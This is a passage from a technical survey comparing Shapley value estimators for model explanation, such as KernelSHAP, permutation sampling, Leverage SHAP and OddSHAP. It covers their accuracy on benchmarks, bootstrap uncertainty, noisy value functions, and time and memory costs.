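| Pairs drawn | Variance with replacement | Variance without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 39.75 | 19.875 |
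| 3 | 26.5 | 0 |

With the SHAP library's default budget, drawing without replacement can improve the estimates a lot for 12 features but makes almost no difference overall for 20 features, where the budget covers only 0.2% of all subsets.

Aanes found that his method was about as accurate as the one in the shapr package, which draws with replacement but weights subsets by their expected frequencies instead of their observed ones. Both methods used the same number of distinct subsets in each run. This probably explains the similar results, since a repeated draw needs no new evaluation when the program has stored the value.

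### Uncertainty without replacement

The usual bootstrap estimates a result's uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement, recomputing the result each time and measuring how much it varies. Evaluating every subset gives exact Shapley values, but this bootstrap still gives them a nonzero uncertainty.

If the program has evaluated n of the N subsets of some size, Aanes's Symmetric bootstrap includes each evaluated subset once with probability n/N, and zero times or twice with probability (1 − n/N)/2 each. The count has mean 1 and variance 1 − n/N, which falls to zero when n reaches N. With 20 of 40 subsets evaluated, every resample leaves out five of the evaluated subsets, uses ten once and uses five twice.

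Aanes compared the bootstrap estimates with the actual scatter over 300 complete runs, for a linear model on one life expectancy dataset. With 5 features and 14 of the 30 subsets, the Symmetric bootstrap sometimes slightly underestimated the standard deviations. The Doubled half bootstrap, an older method for samples without replacement, did much worse. On average, about 50 of its 300 resamples did not determine a unique solution, compared with about 16 for the Symmetric bootstrap. With 16 features and 400 of the 65,534 subsets, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates, close to the actual scatter, while the shapr package's bootstrap underestimated the standard deviations for most features.

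## Measured accuracy: when the estimators agree and when they do not

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the semivalue and least-squares methods "do not show significant differences". They were comparing the methods' formulas, which they went on to unify. Their experiments did find differences.

One study compared the estimators on the census, news and bankruptcy datasets, which have 12, 60 and 96 features. For each dataset, it trained a boosted-tree model and then a neural network to imitate that model on partly masked inputs. This network supplied the value function v for every method. The reference values came from running KernelSHAP until it met a convergence threshold. Sampling complementary pairs brought KernelSHAP closer to the reference, and running each ordering in both directions did the same for permutation sampling.

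A long KernelSHAP run is a sensible reference because its estimates converge to the Shapley values, but it cannot distinguish between two methods whose errors are both smaller than its own. Computing the exact values for the census data takes only 4,096 evaluations per prediction.

### Networks that learn to predict Shapley values

The same experiments included FastSHAP and SimSHAP, which do no sampling when they explain a prediction. Each trains a neural network that takes an input and returns all d shares in one pass. This is known as amortised estimation, because the heavy computation of a single training run is spread over many explanations that each take little computation.

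During training, SimSHAP draws an input and a few dozen subsets, computes the unbiased KernelSHAP estimate from them, and moves the network's output towards that estimate. FastSHAP trains directly on the squared gaps of the least-squares problem, without forming an estimate, and then corrects the shares so that they add up to v(N) − v(empty). SimSHAP has no such correction, so its shares are not guaranteed to add up exactly to this total.

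An estimate from 64 subsets can be far from the true shares, but a network can still learn the right answer from many of them. Write the training target as φ + e, where φ is the vector of true shares and e is the sampling noise. If e averages to zero, the expected squared distance between the network's output g and the target is

E|g − φ − e|² = |g − φ|² + E|e|²,

because the cross term, −2(g − φ) · E[e], vanishes. The noise adds a constant that g cannot change, so the best output is still φ. Zhang and colleagues prove this for noise that is independent of the input, but it is enough for the noise to average to zero at each input. A bias in the targets would not disappear this way, and the network would learn it.

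This is why the choice of estimator for the targets matters less here. In the worked game, a target from 64 draws of unbiased KernelSHAP has a total variance of 273/64, or about 4.3. Permutation sampling with 64 evaluations gives 36/32, or about 1.1. Zhang and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds on tabular data. If a network averaged 1,000 fresh targets perfectly, its variance would be 0.004 with KernelSHAP targets and 0.001 with permutation targets. These still differ fourfold, but the network's fitting error is likely to be much larger than either. On the bankruptcy data, SimSHAP's average distance from the reference fell from 0.152 after 100 rounds to 0.098 after 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.0007, it was 0.224.

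The averaging also needs enough inputs. On the Iris flower data, the average distance between the network's output and the estimated shares was 0.577 with five training inputs and 0.033 with all 120. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network with few inputs is more likely to learn the noise.

### The image experiment

For images, Zhang and colleagues scored the methods with insertion and deletion curves instead of measuring the distance from the Shapley values. They divided each CIFAR-10 picture into 256 regions of 2 by 2 pixels. Insertion starts from a blurred picture, restores the regions in order of their shares, and tracks how fast the model's score for the class rises. Deletion blanks the regions in the same order and tracks how fast the score falls. The result is the area under each curve, which should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

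| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SimSHAP | 0.757 ± 0.117 | −0.302 ± 0.063 |
| FastSHAP | 0.748 ± 0.082 | −0.133 ± 0.055 |
| KernelSHAP, v from the imitating network | 0.542 ± 0.052 | −0.305 ± 0.152 |
| KernelSHAP, v from the original model | 0.430 ± 0.064 | −0.443 ± 0.157 |

In this experiment, SimSHAP and FastSHAP tie on insertion but not on deletion. Their insertion scores differ by 0.009, less than an eighth of either spread. Training SimSHAP for 1,000 rounds instead of 600 lowered its score from 0.777 to 0.703, a change eight times as large as that gap. Their deletion scores differ by 0.169, nearly three times their spreads.

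The KernelSHAP rows give reason for caution about the metrics. KernelSHAP with the original model has the lowest insertion score in the table but the best deletion score. The two KernelSHAP rows use the same estimator with different value functions, and their insertion scores differ by 0.112. That is twelve times the difference between SimSHAP and FastSHAP, even though the choice of value function has nothing to do with sampling error.

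### Eight games with known answers

To compare estimators directly, researchers need games whose exact Shapley values they can compute. In their 2026 benchmark for OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues used eight such games and explained 30 predictions in each. Two come from deep networks, a DistilBERT sentiment classifier for film reviews and the vision transformer ViT16. These have 14 and 16 features, few enough to evaluate every subset. The other six come from boosted-tree models, for which a fast algorithm computes the exact values.

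The table gives mean squared errors, in millionths, for five of the games at 76 to 115 evaluations per feature. "Sample reuse" is the plain weighted average of the sampled values, which is unbiased KernelSHAP with every subset size equally likely.

| Estimator | DistilBERT (14 features) | ViT16 (16) | Estate (15) | Cancer (30) | CG60 (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,705 | 1,722 | 2,281 | 5,521 |
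| Sample reuse | 750 | 120 | 28,000 | 22,000 | 2,100 |
| SVARM | 370 | 57 | 33,000 | 3,500 | 970 |
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 120 | 5,300 | 110 | 140 |
| Leverage SHAP | 77 | 35 | 340 | 32 | 25 |
| PolySHAP, third order | 80 | 38 | 0.32 | 40 | – |
| Regression MSR with trees | 31 | 10 | 13 | 300 | 76 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 13 | 0.51 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

On the two deep networks, sample reuse and permutation sampling have nearly the same error. On CG60, a tree model of synthetic data, permutation sampling has one-fifteenth the error of sample reuse, Leverage SHAP has about one-sixth the error of permutation sampling, and OddSHAP has a quarter of the error of Leverage SHAP. The largest and smallest errors on CG60 differ by a factor of about 340. On Estate, the error of sample reuse is close to 90,000 times that of third-order PolySHAP.

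Sample reuse and permutation sampling can therefore tie on one game and differ by a factor of 200 on another, as they do on Cancer. Sample reuse benefits from using each evaluation for every feature, and permutation sampling benefits from averaging differences instead of raw values. These advantages roughly cancel in the games with 14 or 16 features and strong interactions. In the Cancer and CG60 games, a feature adds a similar amount to most subsets, so permutation sampling is far more accurate.

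High-order interactions explain another reversal. Zhou and colleagues' fractional factorial design evaluates a predetermined set of subsets and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. Its error, in millionths, was 0.64 on Cancer, below every method in the table, and 1,600 on DistilBERT, above every method in the table. Fumagalli and colleagues used 100,000 evaluations per game to estimate how much of each game's variation came from interactions of each size. They found almost none beyond the fifth order in the tree models, but a substantial amount in the deep networks.

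Mean and median errors can also favor different methods. In the Crime game, which has 101 features, Regression MSR has a lower mean error than Leverage SHAP (0.56 against 0.75) but a higher median error (0.36 against 0.27), so a few predictions with very large errors raise Leverage SHAP's mean.

### Other benchmarks

Witter and colleagues compared estimators on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature, averaging at least ten runs. They divided the squared error by the squared length of the true vector of shares, which makes datasets comparable. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

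| Estimator | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Linear MSR | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Linear MSR and Tree MSR are Regression MSR with a linear and a tree surrogate, respectively. Tree MSR's error is 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, but in terms of distance, the worst method in the table is off by about 4% and the best by about 1%. Either may be accurate enough for finding the three most important features.

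On the Real Estate data, all five methods had errors between 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. In Fumagalli and colleagues' Estate game, which uses the same data, permutation sampling had 16 times the error of Leverage SHAP and 400 times that of Regression MSR. The results differ because of the model. Witter and colleagues explained a neural network against a single baseline, while Fumagalli and colleagues explained boosted trees with 50 background rows. The network probably had almost no interactions among three or more of these features, in which case any method that samples complementary pairs is close to exact.

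The two benchmarks rank Tree MSR and Leverage SHAP in opposite orders on breast cancer data. Tree MSR had a third of Leverage SHAP's error in Witter and colleagues' test and nine times its error in the later one. The tests used different kinds of tree model, value functions, budgets and surrogate software, so these results don't show which difference reversed the order. A method's rank on a dataset therefore depends on the test setup as well as the data.

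Li and colleagues tested Adalina on twelve datasets, averaging over ten random seeds. They allowed 1,000 evaluations per feature on most datasets, 100 on two, and 20 on the largest, which still comes to 61,440 evaluations per explanation. They compared it only with methods whose memory use grows linearly with d, which excluded tree surrogates and KernelSHAP's regression.

All of Li and colleagues' games, and six of Fumagalli and colleagues' eight, come from tree models, because exact Shapley values can be computed for these at any size. People who explain tree models rarely need these estimators, since they can use the same fast exact algorithm. Tree games may also favor methods that fit trees as surrogates. Witter and colleagues' results on smaller datasets partly address this concern, because the model there was a neural network, and on the Adult census data Tree MSR's error was 31 times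 lower than Leverage SHAP's. But there is no comparable evidence for neural networks with hundreds of features, where estimators are most useful and the exact values are unknown.

### Why the errors sometimes come close

All the estimators that converge have the same limit, so each of them looks accurate with enough evaluations. The squared error of most of them falls in proportion to 1/m, so the ratio between two such errors stays roughly constant as the budget grows, even though the difference shrinks towards zero. A less accurate method therefore needs more evaluations to reach the same error. To match OddSHAP's error on CG60, sample reuse would need about 340 times the budget, or 1.9 million evaluations.

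Some methods agree because they are nearly the same estimator. Liu and colleagues showed that when draws are independent, the sampling distribution and the surrogate determine the leading error. Linear MSR and Leverage SHAP use the same distribution and the same surrogate, an additive function. Leverage SHAP fits this function and reports its coefficients. Linear MSR fits it on nine tenths of the draws, corrects the result with the remaining tenth, and averages over ten such splits. Linear MSR's average error was 17% higher than Leverage SHAP's, though its error was lower on three of the eight datasets. Witter and colleagues prove that when the fit and the correction use the same draws, the correction is zero and the two estimators return identical shares.

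Pairing similarly brings methods closer together, because it makes two-way interaction terms redundant. A third-order fit can still improve on an additive one, but only for some games. On DistilBERT, third-order PolySHAP has 378 odd coefficients to fit with about 720 pairs, and it does no better than Leverage SHAP. On Estate it has 470 coefficients and about 860 pairs, a slightly worse ratio, yet its error is a thousand times lower. Interactions in the Estate tree model mostly involve few features, so the extra terms capture nearly all of the odd part. On DistilBERT, the third-order fit leaves out higher-order interactions.

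The worked game shows how much the estimators can differ when every evaluation is exact, and how other conditions change those differences. Every row uses two evaluations besides v(empty) and v(N). The KernelSHAP rows come from the large-sample formula because two evaluations are often too few to determine a solution.

| Estimator | Squared error, v exact | After adding 100 to every value | With random errors in each evaluation |
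|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 136.5 | 33,436.5 | 436.5 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, paired | 79.5 | 79.5 | 379.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 43.5 | 43.5 | 343.5 |
| Permutation sampling | 36 | 36 | 436 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1.5 | 1.5 | 301.5 |

With exact values, the errors differ by a factor of 91. Adding a constant to v makes this gap much larger, because only the estimator that does not cancel the constant becomes less accurate. In the last column, each of the two evaluations has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10, and the factor falls to 1.4.

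Random errors of this kind arise when a program estimates v(S) from a fresh handful of background rows for each subset, or when v(S) is the score of a model that someone retrains with a new random seed. No surrogate can predict them. They add 300 to the squared error of every least-squares method in the table, paired or not, and 400 to that of permutation sampling, which uses each noisy value in two shares. The gap grows with the number of features. If τ² is the variance of the random error, it adds

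2(d − 1) H_{d−1} τ²/m

to KernelSHAP's squared error and 2(d − 1)² τ²/m to that of permutation sampling. With 100 features, the second is 19 times the first. In a noisy game, methods that reuse every evaluation for every feature therefore tend to converge on a common error, and orderings fall behind. Witter and colleagues also tested noisy values and found Tree MSR particularly resilient.

If the program uses the same background rows for every subset, the error does not vary between evaluations. It changes the game's payoffs, so all the estimators converge to the same slightly wrong shares, and sampling more subsets cannot correct them.

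### What a ranking can hide

Insertion and deletion curves depend only on the order of the features. In the worked game, the true shares are (10, 7, 1). For the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, unbiased KernelSHAP returned (14, 11, −7), with a squared error of 96, and KernelSHAP returned (8, 5, 5), with a squared error of 24. Unbiased KernelSHAP ranked the features correctly despite its larger error, while KernelSHAP left features 2 and 3 tied. If the program breaks the tie by placing feature 3 ahead of feature 2, the normalised insertion area falls from 0.56 to 0.39.

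Exact Shapley values do not always score best on faithfulness metrics. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) studies global feature importance, where v(S) is the score of a model retrained on the features in S. It measures deletion faithfulness, which is how much the retrained model's performance drops when a method's top-ranked features are removed. The exact Shapley ranking could be computed in four settings and was the most faithful in only one. The paper's own method estimates a different semivalue, with extra weight on the smallest and largest subsets. It is on the frontier of speed and faithfulness in four of six cases.

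Scores on these metrics are therefore weak evidence of whether two estimators have similar errors, or of which one has the smaller error. The metrics may still be right for selecting features. Someone doing that could reasonably prefer a semivalue other than Shapley's, and the distance to the Shapley values would then not matter.

### Time and memory

Comparing estimators by number of evaluations assumes that evaluating v takes most of the time. Fumagalli and colleagues checked this by simulating evaluations that take 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 second. OddSHAP kept its lead even at 0.001 seconds, although it and Regression MSR need more computation beyond the evaluations than Leverage SHAP or permutation sampling. At larger budgets, the regression takes up most of OddSHAP's running time. Unless the user caps the number of interaction terms, the regression needs about 5 billion operations for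 10,000 evaluations and 5 trillion for 100,000.

Using the same draws to both fit and correct the trees makes Regression MSR 2.6 to 9.9 times faster than using the ten-way split, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large.

Memory matters when there are thousands of players, as there can be when the players are training examples. KernelSHAP's regression needs a d-by-d matrix, where d is the number of players. At eight bytes per number, the matrix takes a manageable 75 megabytes or so for 3,072 features, but 20 gigabytes for 50,000 training examples. For those 50,000 examples, Adalina would need to store only about 100,000 numbers, which take less than a megabyte.

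Amortised networks shift computation to training. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, KernelSHAP took 4.4 seconds on the census data, 66 seconds on the news data and 24 minutes on CIFAR-10, whereas SimSHAP never took more than a tenth of a second. Training SimSHAP took 7.5 minutes, 7.6 minutes and 5.4 hours respectively, equivalent to about 100 KernelSHAP runs on the census data, seven on the news data and 13 or 14 on the images. FastSHAP trained about three times faster than SimSHAP on the images but more slowly on the tabular data.

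### Choosing an estimator

Linear models, tree ensembles and models with few features rarely need an estimator. The DistilBERT game has 16,384 subsets, so at a millisecond per evaluation, computing the exact Shapley values takes about 16 seconds.

In other cases, the budget per feature is a good place to start. Below about ten evaluations per feature, there are too few draws to learn interactions, so Leverage SHAP or KernelSHAP with complementary pairs is a safe choice. At the smallest budgets, a tree-based method may do better. Witter and colleagues report that Proxy SPEX, which keeps only the largest interactions of a fitted tree ensemble, outperforms KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per feature but does worse beyond that. Budgets this small are common when each evaluation is a full training run. For example, Liu, Parilina and Zhao set their default sample size at no more than five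 subsets per feature. Most of the benchmarks above used at least 40, so they provide little evidence about such small budgets.

With 40 or more evaluations per feature, surrogates with interactions usually improve accuracy. At 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's in the games for which Fumagalli and colleagues plotted this comparison. Regression MSR with trees did about as well as OddSHAP on the deep networks. Neither method is guaranteed to help, and Regression MSR did not in the Cancer game. To check whether such a surrogate is likely to help, one can fit an additive function to some of the paired evaluations and see how well it predicts the differences v(S) − v(complement) in the others. If it predicts them almost perfectly, a more elaborate surrogate has little error left to remove.

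Unbiasedness matters when averaging many estimates, because averaging removes most of the variance but keeps any bias they share. This applies to the training targets of an amortised network and to global importance scores that average over a dataset. For a single explanation, KernelSHAP's small bias hardly matters.

Permutation sampling is rarely the most accurate method in these benchmarks, but its additive recovery property can be a reason to choose it. It is also hard to get badly wrong, because it doesn't require inverting a matrix, fitting a surrogate that could overfit, or subtracting a level of v.
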